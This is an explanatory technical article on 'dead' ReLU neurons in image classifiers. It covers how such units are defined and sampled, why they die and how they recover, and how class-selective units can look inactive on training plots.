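# Dead and nearly dead neurons in trained classifiers: does low activity mean a unit is useless?

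## What is a dead neuron, and what does a training plot show of it?

A dead neuron is a unit in a neural network that outputs zero for every input. The term applies mainly to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns every negative number into zero. Dead neurons take up memory and computing time while adding nothing to the network's answers, and a large number of them can be a sign that training has gone wrong. Engineers usually look for them by plotting the activity of the units during training. A unit may be dead if its line runs along the bottom of the plot.

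A unit with a flat line in a training plot may not be dead. Some of these units output zero on every input, but others respond to a small share of inputs, perhaps the images of a single class, and the network may depend on them for those inputs.

### From an image to a class score

An image classifier takes in an image and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories of the ImageNet collection. Between the pixels and the answer lie layers of hidden units ("unit" and "neuron" are two words for the same thing). Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation. An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the unit's output, and for ReLU the rule is

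output = max(0, pre-activation).

A pre-activation of 2.3 passes through unchanged, and one of −2.3 becomes 0. A unit "fires" on an input when its output is above zero.

The last layer computes one score per class. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A unit in the last hidden layer contributes to each class score its output multiplied by the weight for that class, so a unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to any score. Units in earlier layers contribute in the same way to the pre-activations of the layer above them. It is normal for a unit to output zero on one image, since about half the hidden units in a freshly initialised ReLU network do so on any given input.

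In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, a unit applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. This produces a grid of outputs called a feature map. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) counts each filter as one neuron, and *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) likewise treats an entire feature map as one unit. Here, too, a filter and its feature map count as one unit.

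### How strictly to take "dead"

Riera, Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Training Thinner and Deeper Neural Networks*, classify a ReLU unit by where its training inputs fall relative to a boundary set by its weights and bias. The unit fires on one side of the boundary and is silent on the other. It is dead if all the training inputs fall on the silent side, and nonlinear if some fall on each side. If all of them fall on the firing side, the unit is called linear, because ReLU then leaves all its pre-activations unchanged. For a feature map, they use the largest pre-activation on the grid, so one firing position is enough to keep the unit alive.

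Even this definition depends on the data. A neuron is called dead if it never fires on the training set, but *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one possible cause of a silent unit is a sample that does not cover the region where the unit fires. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter language model OPT, more than 70 percent of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. This is strong evidence that the model does not use those neurons, though some might fire on a different collection.

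Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested for dead units in the strict sense in image classifiers. They called a filter inactive if its largest absolute activation, over all positions of all training images, did not exceed 10⁻¹², which is effectively zero. In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 71 percent of the convolutional filters were inactive in the setting that gave the lowest error for the optimiser and type of regularisation used. Setting these filters to exactly zero did not change the test error. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ gave comparable counts, so few filters can have had a maximum between the two values. Units that are inactive by a test like this one are useless, at least on data resembling the training set.

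A full pass over the training set takes time, and most people want a count while training is still running, so they look at less data. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define an inactive neuron over the entire training set, but in practice they check 512 training examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet, and report that this is enough to track dead units. monitorch's *Activations*, a tutorial for a tool that monitors networks during training, uses only a single batch, the examples that the network processes in one training step. It defines a neuron as dead if it passes on no information for any example in the batch.

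The more rarely a unit fires, the more likely it is to look dead in a sample. If a unit fires on a share *f* of all inputs, the chance that it stays silent on *n* inputs drawn at random is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. In a batch of 256, a unit that fires on 1 percent of inputs looks dead about 8 percent of the time, and one that fires on 0.1 percent looks dead about 77 percent of the time. The sample of 2,048 ImageNet images is much less likely to miss such units, but it still has a 13 percent chance of missing a unit that fires on every image of one class in a thousand and on nothing else.

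The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features. Many of these features are tied to rare topics, so *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead only if its activation stays at or below a small threshold for 10,000 training steps, or ten to fifty million tokens (word pieces). The paper also logs the share of features silent within one batch, but calls that figure noisy because it often marks rare features as dead.

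The other way to loosen the definition is to let the unit fire a little. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, which mostly studies game-playing agents rather than classifiers, uses two such rules. One counts a unit as alive if its average output is above 0.01, and the other if it fires on at least 1 percent of the game screens. He calls all other units dead "to keep the wording simple", but acknowledges that some of them still give a small output on a few screens. The two rules gave the same count in 48 of 54 runs on the game Breakout, and in the other six they differed by at most 10 units in a layer of 64. He warns against comparing counts made with different rules or on different screens. *Nearly dead* is a more accurate name for a unit that fires on almost no inputs or whose average output is close to zero.

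### Activation functions that never settle at zero

All of this depends on ReLU having both zero output and zero slope for negative pre-activations. Training uses the slope to adjust a unit's weights, so a ReLU unit that outputs zero on all the data also stops learning. Other activation functions separate these properties. Swish and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, give small negative outputs for moderately negative pre-activations, and their slope approaches zero gradually. The older tanh function maps every pre-activation to a value between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends.

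A plot of average activity is nearly useless for detecting dead tanh units. If a unit's pre-activation is far above zero on every input, its output stays at about 1 and its line on the plot is high, yet the unit passes no information about the input to the next layer and barely learns. Another tanh unit might average zero while being as active as possible, with its output swinging between −1 and 1 from image to image.

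Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compared many activation functions in networks that learn one task after another. A single threshold would have meant something different for each function because their output ranges differ so much. Lillo and Cheney therefore measured a "saturation fraction", the share of units stuck in an unresponsive state, with a criterion suited to each family: output close to 1 or −1 for tanh, output near zero for ReLU, and output small relative to the statistics of the batch for functions such as Swish and Leaky ReLU. In a separate experiment, they rescaled all the pre-activations for one epoch (one pass through the training data) and watched the network recover. There they called a unit saturated when the slope of its activation function fell below 10⁻³. They also computed the fraction of the range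 from −100 to 100 in which each function's slope is below that threshold. This fraction is half for ReLU and works out at about 96 percent for tanh.

These criteria are sensible, but they don't all measure the same thing. A unit with low output relative to the batch may still respond to its inputs and learn, whereas a strictly dead ReLU unit does neither. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so a unit whose pre-activation is always negative still passes on a reduced signal. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call such units "almost dead", on the hypothesis that they contribute little to the predictions, and pruning them gave results as good as or better than those of rival methods. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that learn by trial and error, calls a neuron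 "silent" only if its activation and its gradient (the signal that changes its weights) are both zero. It argues that a unit with near-zero output can still contribute to learning.

### What goes into an average

Three quantities are usually enough to describe a ReLU unit's activity. The *firing fraction* is the share of inputs on which the output is above zero. The *mean activation* is the average output over all inputs, including those where the output is zero. The *class-conditional mean* is the average output over images of one class. Morcos and colleagues use class-conditional means to compute their class selectivity index, which scores how strongly a unit favours one class.

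The first two are linked by a simple identity. Suppose a unit fires on *M* of *N* inputs. The zeros add nothing to the sum of its outputs, so that sum is *M* times the average output on the inputs where it fires. Dividing by *N* gives

mean activation = (*M*/*N*) × average output when firing,

and *M*/*N* is the firing fraction. A low mean can therefore come from rare firing or from weak firing, and the mean alone cannot tell the two apart. A unit that outputs 5 on one input in a hundred has a mean of 0.05. So does a unit that outputs 0.05 on everything. The first behaves like a detector that is off most of the time and loud when it is on; the second hums along at a constant level and, having the same output for every image, cannot help to distinguish one from another.

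When every class has the same number of images, a neuron's mean activation is the average of its mean activations on each class, so the contribution from any one class is divided by the number of classes. A neuron that outputs 2 on every image of one class and 0 on all others has a mean activation of 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with a thousand.

### How the plot comes about

To make an activity plot, a monitoring tool records a layer's outputs at some training steps, reduces them to one number per unit or per layer, and plots that number against time. For example, a unit in a ten-class network might have a feature map of 8 by 8 positions. On images of one class, the unit outputs 3.2 at the position where its pattern appears and 0 at the other 63. On all other images it outputs 0.

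Averaging over positions, as Morcos and colleagues do before computing class means, lowers 3.2 to 0.05. Taking the maximum, as Mehta and colleagues do, would have kept it at 3.2. Averaging over a batch with equal numbers of each class then lowers the value from 0.05 to 0.005. If the busiest units in the layer have means around 5 and all units share one linear axis on a plot 500 pixels high, this unit's line runs half a pixel above the bottom, where nobody would see it. A logarithmic axis would show the line, but it cannot show a value of exactly zero.

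Smoothing hides a different sort of activity, the occasional spikes that show a unit is responding to a few unusual images. Many plotting tools smooth a jagged line by drawing a moving average. If such a unit fires in one logged batch out of a hundred, a moving average over a hundred batches reduces the spike to a hundredth of its height.

Plots for a whole layer don't show individual units. For each layer, monitorch plots the death rate, which is the share of neurons that are dead in the sense above, and the activation rate, which is the share of outputs that are active. In the tutorial's example, a small network learns to read handwritten digits with good accuracy, yet two of its layers end up "half dead". Each batch held 256 images, roughly 26 of each digit, so a unit that reliably fired for one digit would very likely have been active, and many of the units counted as dead are probably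 silent on other images too. But a unit that responds only to an unusual way of writing a 7 could be silent for a whole batch and still be useful. The tutorial advises keeping death rates low because a dead neuron contributes nothing to the network. This reasoning is sound for strictly dead units but too strong for units that were silent on one batch.

In the same example, the output layer's activation rate falls during training and settles at about 10 percent, because for each image one of the ten outputs is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. The output for the digit 7 is therefore near zero on nine images out of ten, but the classifier needs it to recognize 7s.

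### Three units behind one flat line

A ReLU unit whose line lies near zero on the plot may be dead, fire rarely, or fire often with small outputs. The table shows invented figures for one unit of each kind, along with the results of Norton's two counting rules.

| Unit | Firing fraction | Average output when firing | Mean activation | Alive if mean is above 0.01? | Alive if it fires on at least 1% of inputs? |
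|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | none | 0 | no | no |
| Rarely firing | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 | no | no |
| Small outputs | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | no | yes |

On a linear axis that runs up to 5, the three lines coincide. The 1 percent rule picks out the unit with small outputs, which may matter more than you would expect from its size, because the next layer can multiply those outputs by a large weight. Neither rule separates the dead unit from the one that fires rarely. The maximum output over the whole training set separates them, because it is 0 for the dead unit and at least 5 for the other. If the rarely firing unit fires on the images of just one class in a thousand, its mean output for that class is 5, as high as that of the most active units on the plot.

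## How does a ReLU unit die, and can it recover?

A dead ReLU unit cannot learn, because training adjusts a unit's weights using only the inputs on which it fires. Units usually die when training steps push their weights and bias too far, and they recover only if something other than their own gradient changes their pre-activations.

### Why a silent unit stops learning

Write *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* for the pre-activation of a unit with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and *h* for its output. Training tries to lower the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. To decide how to change the weight *w*ᵢ, the training algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

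∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = (∂*L*/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂*z*) × (∂*z*/∂*w*ᵢ).

The factor ∂*L*/∂*h* is the error signal, written δ below. It comes from the layers above and is positive when a smaller output would lower the loss. The factor ∂*z*/∂*w*ᵢ is simply the input *x*ᵢ. Between them stands the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when *z* is negative. Therefore

∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = δ*x*ᵢ if *z* > 0, and 0 if *z* < 0.

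The derivative for the bias is the same with *x*ᵢ replaced by 1. Gradient descent averages these derivatives over a batch, multiplies the average by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

Only the inputs on which the unit fires contribute to its average gradient. If it fires on ten images out of 50,000, it learns from those ten, and if it fires on none, its gradient is exactly zero.

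A ReLU unit that fires on few inputs learns slowly. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a single unit with normally distributed inputs and a linear target. Near the solution, the remaining error in almost every direction of weight space is multiplied at each step by 1 − η*p*, where η is the learning rate and *p* is the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires. With a learning rate of 0.1, a unit that fires on half its inputs halves this error in about 14 steps, while one that fires on 1 percent needs about 690. Simulations of a single unit agreed closely with the analysis. Douglas and Yu conclude that the trouble with "dying" units is potentially slow learning, which is a fair description as long as *p* is above zero.

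### A death in one step

Take a unit with one input that always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1. The unit fires on every possible input. Now let training take one step on the input 1, with an error signal of 6 and a learning rate of 0.2. The pre-activation is 0.6, so the slope is 1, and the derivatives for the weight and the bias are both 6. The step subtracts 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from each:

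new weight = 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7
new bias = 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1.

The pre-activation is now −1.1 on the input 0, −1.8 on the input 1, and between these values on every other input, so the unit is dead. The error signal indicated that the output on one input should be smaller, perhaps only slightly, but the step was so large that the unit now outputs zero on every input. Error signals from other inputs might have increased the output at the next step, but they no longer reach the weights.

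With a learning rate of 0.02, the weight would have been 0.38 and the bias −0.02, so the unit would still fire on every input above about 0.05. In this example, any learning rate of 0.05 or more kills the unit.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same kind of overshoot in sparse autoencoders. At very high learning rates, large weight updates sent more features below zero in a single step.

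### Recovery through the layers below

A dead unit's own weights get no gradient, but its inputs may still change. Unless the unit is in the first hidden layer, they are the outputs of other units, whose weights go on changing. Suppose a unit has weights (−1, 2) and a bias of −0.5. If its inputs are (0.4, 0.1), its pre-activation is

−0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7,

and it is silent. If the layer below later produces (0.4, 0.6) for the same image, the pre-activation becomes

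−0.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The unit fires again and starts to learn, though its weights and bias have not moved.

This kind of recovery is a side effect of other learning. The gradient that a unit passes to the layer below is also multiplied by the slope of ReLU, which is zero for a dead unit, so a dead unit has no influence on the units below it, which change because of the live units beside it. If a whole layer is dead and no connection leads around it, the layers below get no gradient and none of the dead layer's units can recover.

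Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call a dead unit "tentatively dead" if a change in its inputs could make it fire again, and "permanently dead" if no change could. A unit is permanently dead if its inputs come from ReLUs and its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Those inputs are never negative, so every product of weight and input is zero or less, and the negative bias keeps the total below zero. The unit in the one-step example, with a weight of −0.7 and a bias of −1.1, would be permanently dead if a ReLU supplied its input.

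Units whose weights and bias are all negative are rare at the start of training. If each weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, a unit with ten inputs has a 1 in 2,048 chance of starting this way. Training can produce more of these units because, when the inputs are never negative, a positive error signal lowers the bias and every weight whose input is above zero.

A dead unit in the first hidden layer cannot recover through changes to earlier weights, because its inputs are the training images themselves. Shin and Karniadakis therefore conclude that such a unit never revives once it is dead on the whole input domain. A unit that is silent only on the training set could still fire on different images.

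The sparse autoencoder paper shows that a unit can recover even when it receives no gradient itself. Some features were silent because their pre-activations were negative. As a learned bias in the network adjusted to the mean of the data, these pre-activations slowly rose towards zero, and some of the features revived. When the experimenters froze the bias, the pre-activations stayed flat throughout training.

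Claims that ReLU units recover easily often concern units that are inactive on only some training examples. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) states that ReLU nodes rarely stay dead during an entire optimisation. In its toy example, a unit is inactive on the current training example, so its weights do not change at that step, but it becomes active again on a later example. A unit that is inactive on every example cannot recover this way.

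### Momentum, weight decay and normalisation

The steps described so far depend only on the current gradient, but most training uses momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients. In one common form, each new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current gradient. A unit's weights therefore keep changing for a while after its gradient reaches zero.

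In the one-step example, momentum would reduce the first step to a tenth of its size, leaving a weight of 0.38 and a bias of −0.02, so the unit would survive that step. But if the next few examples produce no error signal, the average keeps lowering the weight and bias, and after the third step the unit outputs zero on every input. The weight and bias then continue towards −0.7 and −1.1, the values that the single large step gave. An opposing error signal on the second or third example could have saved the unit.

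Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, studied this in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. On four datasets, shrinking the spread of the target values led to more dead units, but only when training used momentum. Their analysis of a single unit suggests that this happens because, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum above about 0.7, the weights swing back and forth around the best solution instead of approaching it steadily. For normally distributed inputs, whether the unit fires depends on its bias divided by the length of its weight vector, and it is practically dead when this ratio is below about −4. If the targets are small, the best weights are small too, and a swing can easily take the weights close to zero while the bias is negative. They also found that the problem was worse in deeper networks,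 including those with residual connections. Momentum can carry a classifier's weights past zero in the same way, although a classifier has no numerical targets to shrink.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, still acts on a dead unit. If it shrinks the bias at the same rate, the pre-activation shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so the unit stays dead. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) shows this in a small network with one hidden layer. The weights of the live units gathered into a few directions, while the dead units kept their scattered directions and their amplitudes vanished.

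Many training programs exempt biases from weight decay, which can revive a dead unit by shrinking its weights while leaving a positive bias unchanged. Suppose a unit has a weight of −2 and a bias of 0.5, and its inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Its pre-activation is at most −0.5, so it never fires. Once decay has brought the weight above −1, the unit fires on the smallest inputs. If the bias is negative, as in the one-step example, shrinking the weights moves the pre-activation toward that bias, and the unit stays dead.

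Batch normalisation takes each pre-activation, subtracts the unit's average over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. While the offset is zero, a unit cannot be silent on a whole batch, because values with an average of zero cannot all be negative. But the offset can move during training. With a scale of 1 and an offset of −4, the unit fires only on inputs whose pre-activation was more than four standard deviations above average. If there are no such inputs, the scale and offset get no gradient either.

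Two studies found that normalisation reduces the number of dead units but does not eliminate them. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) counted dead units in a ReLU network. Without batch normalisation, 0, 17 and 34 percent of units were dead in the three convolutional layers, and 75 and 42 percent in the two dense layers. These shares were substantially lower with batch normalisation. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found fewer dead or saturated units with normalisation in several continual-learning architectures. It used layer normalisation for vision transformers and batch normalisation for the rest.

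### Networks that are dead from the start

Some units are dead from the start because their random initial weights keep them from ever firing. Shin and Karniadakis calculated how common this is in the first layer. If the biases start at zero and the inputs fill a ball centred on zero, no unit starts dead. If the biases are random, the share of units that start dead depends on the size of the inputs. For one-dimensional inputs within about 0.58 of zero, with weights and biases drawn from the same normal distribution, one third of the units start dead, so a network that needs 200 live units should start with 300.

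Depth creates the more serious risk that an entire layer is silent and cuts off the layers above it from the input. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, trained networks with ten layers of two units each to reproduce |*x*|, which two ReLU units can represent exactly. In more than 90 percent of 1,000 runs, the network collapsed to a constant. They also proved that a network that is constant at initialisation stays constant under any gradient-based training. In simulations with ten layers, the chance that a network was constant at initialisation was about 60 percent at a width of three units, more than 10 percent at a width of five, and less than 1 percent at a width of ten.

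Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, give a simple argument for why width helps so much. With symmetric random weights, a unit is silent on a given input with probability ½, so all *n* units of a layer are silent with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The input gets through *k* layers with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. The network is alive if at least one input gets through, so its chance of being alive is at least this high. They also derived an upper bound,

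(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−*n*² − *n*))^(*k* − 1),

and simulations of 1,024 random networks, with widths up to 15 and depths up to 256, stayed between the two.

By the lower bound, a network of 100 layers needs only 14 units per layer to have a 99 percent chance of starting alive. Ordinary image classifiers have far more, and many also have residual connections, which carry signals around a dead layer. Death of the whole network at initialisation is therefore a problem for very narrow networks. For those, Lu and colleagues propose picking one weight or bias at random in each unit above the first layer and drawing its value from positive numbers only. Rister and Rubin suggest flipping the signs of all the weights and biases in any layer that silences more than half of the inputs still alive.

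### What makes units die during training

In a wide classifier, most of the concern is about single units that stop firing while the rest of the network learns. Douglas and Yu tracked the probability that a unit fires in four networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten runs of each. In the nine-layer VGG network, the probability fell during training in every layer and ended below one half. It was generally lower in layers closer to the output, and the two ResNets followed the same pattern when layers with and without skip connections were considered separately. In the 16-layer VGG network, the probability was lowest near the middle, where one layer ended at about 0.20. These figures are averages over each layer, so they show that firing became sparser but not how many units died.

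Dufort-Labbé and colleagues counted inactive filters in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,904 convolutional filters. They counted a filter as inactive if all its activations stayed below 0.01 in magnitude. The number of inactive filters jumped early in training and then levelled off, and most filters that became inactive were still inactive at the end. Higher learning rates led to more inactive filters, as did smaller batches when the number of training steps was held constant.

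Both changes make training noisier, because a small batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient and a high learning rate magnifies its errors. Noise alone can kill a unit. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model a unit's weight as a random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. Starting from *w*₀, the walk survives *t* steps with probability

erf(*w*₀/√(2η*t*)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. If a unit has an 84 percent chance of surviving at one learning rate, its chance at four times that rate is 52 percent. The model leaves out the fact that gradients become small once a network fits its training data, which is probably why the real counts level off while the model's keep rising.

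They tested the role of noise on a small network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In one run they removed the average gradient from each update, leaving only the random error of the small batch, and about as many units died as in normal training. When they added normally distributed noise to all the weights, far fewer units died. When they added the same kind of noise to live units only, dead units accumulated again. This is good evidence that dead units accumulate because they no longer get the random pushes that might revive them.

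Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also increased the number of dead units in the ResNet-18. Smaller weights keep pre-activations close to zero, where a small change is enough to make a unit stop activating. The researchers later used this effect to remove units on purpose.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found many more dead units with Adam than with gradient descent plus momentum. They hypothesise that the cause is how Adam scales its updates, dividing each one by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. If a unit's gradients have been tiny for a while, the estimate is tiny too, and a sudden noisy gradient can produce a huge step before the estimate catches up. They suggest that increasing the small constant Adam adds to the estimate should reduce the number of deaths.

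Surprisingly, wider versions of the ResNet-18 lost a larger share of their units but still ended with more live ones. A wide network is thus very unlikely to die as a whole, even though it probably contains many dead units.

Some recent reports of "neuron death" involve updates that are too small, unlike the one-step example, where a single large step killed the unit. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, studied language models that do not use ReLU and were trained with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once. They call a unit dead if its gradients and updates stay small throughout training. When a layer has more units than inputs, Muon can give some units much smaller updates than others. Those units learn little, continue to get small updates, and eventually contribute almost nothing. Evening out the updates across units prevented the problem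 in their experiments.

The definition also matters in *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), which counts units as dead within a class. Most of these units are silent for some classes and active for others, so they still have a gradient from the classes on which they fire. The paper reports a surge of dead units late in training, when a network already fits its training data. In one fully connected layer, the dead fraction rose from 14 to 24 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 20 to 56 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Because these units are counted within a class, the late rise need not contradict the early jump and plateau in the ResNet-18.

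### Keeping a gradient alive

The most direct remedy is an activation function with a nonzero slope for negative pre-activations. In leaky ReLU this slope is a small constant α, so an input that makes the pre-activation negative produces a weight gradient of αδ*x*ᵢ instead of zero.

With a leaky ReLU, the unit that one large step left with a weight of −0.7 and a bias of −1.1 can recover, but only if the error signals increase its output. If α = 0.01 and training keeps presenting the input 1 with an error signal of −6, which means the output should be larger, each step adds 0.2 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.012 to both the weight and the bias. This raises the pre-activation by 0.024 per step. The pre-activation therefore takes 75 steps to rise from −1.8 to 0, or 15 steps if α = 0.05, whereas a single step made it negative.

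The benefit of leaky ReLU is less clear in practice than the gradient argument suggests. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw inactive units accumulate with leaky ReLU and Swish as well. Douglas and Yu point out that the 2013 experiments that introduced leaky ReLUs found no substantial difference in results between them and ordinary ReLUs. Rister and Rubin suspect that very small gradients make little difference once training averages them with the larger gradients in a batch. Leaky ReLU ensures that a unit isn't stuck for lack of a gradient, but the unit may still not become useful.

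*How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* combined ReLU with a sine function, whose slope is zero only at isolated points. In the dense layer, 75 percent of units were dead with ReLU alone and 23 percent with the combination. When both networks used batch normalisation, the combined version still had fewer dead units and higher test accuracy.

Riera and colleagues keep ReLU but add a penalty to the loss whenever a unit's largest pre-activation over the training inputs is below 1. Because the penalty depends on the pre-activation and not on the output, ReLU's zero slope does not block its gradient, and it can push a dead unit back towards firing. Further terms penalise units that fire on every input, and inputs for which all or none of a layer's units fire. On handwritten digits, they trained convolutional networks with two, four or eight filters per layer and up to 68 layers. All 54 combinations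 trained successfully with the penalty, compared with 18 without it. On CIFAR-10, the best validation accuracy rose from 73.4 to 76.6 percent, but training took a third longer.

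## How can a unit that looks inactive be selective for a class?

Class selectivity depends on how a unit's output for one class compares with its output for the others. A unit that responds to only one class can therefore be highly selective even though its mean activation over all images is close to zero.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues modelled their class selectivity index on measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells. To compute it, take the unit's mean output for each class. Call the highest of these class means *T*, for the top class, and the mean over all the other classes *R*, for the rest. Then

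selectivity = (*T* − *R*) / (*T* + *R*).

A unit with a mean activation of 3 on its top class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity score of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 0 if the mean is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit responds to only one class.

For a dead unit, both means are 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, a study of whether classifiers need selective units at all, avoid this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator:

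selectivity = (*T* − *R*) / (*T* + *R* + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁷.

A dead unit now scores 0/10⁻⁷ = 0. The constant has no practical effect on other units' scores unless their outputs are tiny. For example, a unit that averages 10⁻⁷ on one class and 0 on the rest would score 0.5 instead of 1.

A score of 0 can therefore mean that a unit is dead or that it responds equally to every class, which matters when researchers average the index over a layer. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a loss term that rewarded selectivity. In a ResNet-20, stronger rewards produced more dead units, whose zeros lowered the average. When the researchers excluded the dead units, average selectivity increased more consistently with the strength of the reward.

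Multiplying all of a unit's outputs by a hundred does not change its index, apart from the effect of ε. Suppose one unit averages 0.5 on pictures of trousers and 0 on everything else, while another averages 3.0 on trousers and 2.5 on everything else. The first scores 1 and the second about 0.09, although the second is six times as active for trousers.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, saw signs of the same mismatch in a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. They mapped its neurons so that those with similar outputs across the test images lie close together, then coloured the map once by each neuron's activity on a picture of trousers and once by its selectivity for trousers. Different clusters stood out in the two colourings, which suggests that the neurons most selective for a class are not necessarily the most active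 for it. The evidence is fairly weak, because they took the activity from a single image and compared the clusters by eye.

### One unit, ten classes or a thousand

Suppose a unit fires only on images of one class. It fires on 60 percent of them, with an average output of 2.0 when it fires, so its mean output for that class is 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. The table shows how this unit would appear in two datasets, each with the same number of images in every class.

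| | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Firing fraction | 6% | 0.06% |
| Mean activation | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| Mean for its own class | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Selectivity index | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Chance of no firing in a random batch of 256 | practically 0 | about 86% |

The unit's firing fraction is 60 percent divided by the number of classes, and its mean activation is 1.2 divided by the same number. One of Norton's counting rules requires a mean activation above 0.01, and the other requires firing on at least 1 percent of inputs. Under either rule, the unit would count as alive with ten classes and dead with a thousand, although its index is 1.2/(1.2 + ε) in both cases.

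With a thousand classes, the chance that the unit stays silent on a whole batch of 256 images is (1 − 0.0006)²⁵⁶, or about 86 percent. Most of these silent batches contain no image on which the unit could have fired, because the chance that a batch has no image from a given class is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77 percent.

The chance of missing this unit falls slowly as the sample grows. With 2,048 images, the number that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used for ImageNet, you would still never see it fire about 29 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fire at least once, you would need about 5,000 images, or 20 batches.

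### How far selectivity can lower the mean

Few units respond to one class and nothing else, so it helps to know what happens at lower scores. With *C* classes of equal size, the mean activation is the average of one class mean of *T* and *C* − 1 class means that average *R*:

mean activation = [*T* + (*C* − 1)*R*] / *C*.

If the index is *s* and ε is negligible, rearranging its definition gives *R* = *T*(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). Substituting this for *R* gives

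mean activation = (*T*/*C*) × [1 + (*C* − 1)(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*)].

| Selectivity index | Mean activation as a share of *T*, 10 classes | The same, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5.4% |
| 0.99 | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |

With a thousand classes, small differences in selectivity score near the top of the scale go with large differences in mean activation. If two units have the same mean activation for their top class, the one that scores 0.9 has an overall mean more than fifty times that of the one that scores 1, because its faint responses to the other 999 classes add up.

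Since *R* cannot be negative, *T* can be at most *C* times the mean activation. A unit with a mean of 0.0012 can average at most 0.012 on any class if there are ten classes, but up to 1.2 on one class if there are a thousand. The same low mean is therefore better evidence of inactivity when there are fewer classes.

Classes of unequal size have a similar effect. If the top class makes up a share *p* of the images, a unit that responds only to that class has a mean activation of *pT*. Suppose one of the ten classes in a medical dataset is a rare disease that makes up 0.1 percent of the images. A unit that fires on 60 percent of those images and no others, with an average output of 2.0 when it fires, again has a firing fraction of 0.06 percent and a mean of 0.0012. Its index is still close to 1, because the index uses class means, which do not depend on how common a class is.

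The invented unit seems to be an extreme case. On CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos measured an average index of 0.22 in a ResNet-20 and 0.35 in a network similar to VGG-16. By the formula, a unit that scores 0.35 with ten classes has a mean of about 53 percent of *T*, so that much selectivity would hardly make it look inactive.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found much higher scores in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with a thousand classes. The average was about 0.85 in each of its two fully connected hidden layers, which corresponds to a mean of 8 or 9 percent of *T*. The highest score among some 5,200 hidden units was 0.94. A unit with that score would have a low mean, about 3 percent of *T*, but this is still thirty times the mean of a unit that responds to only one class.

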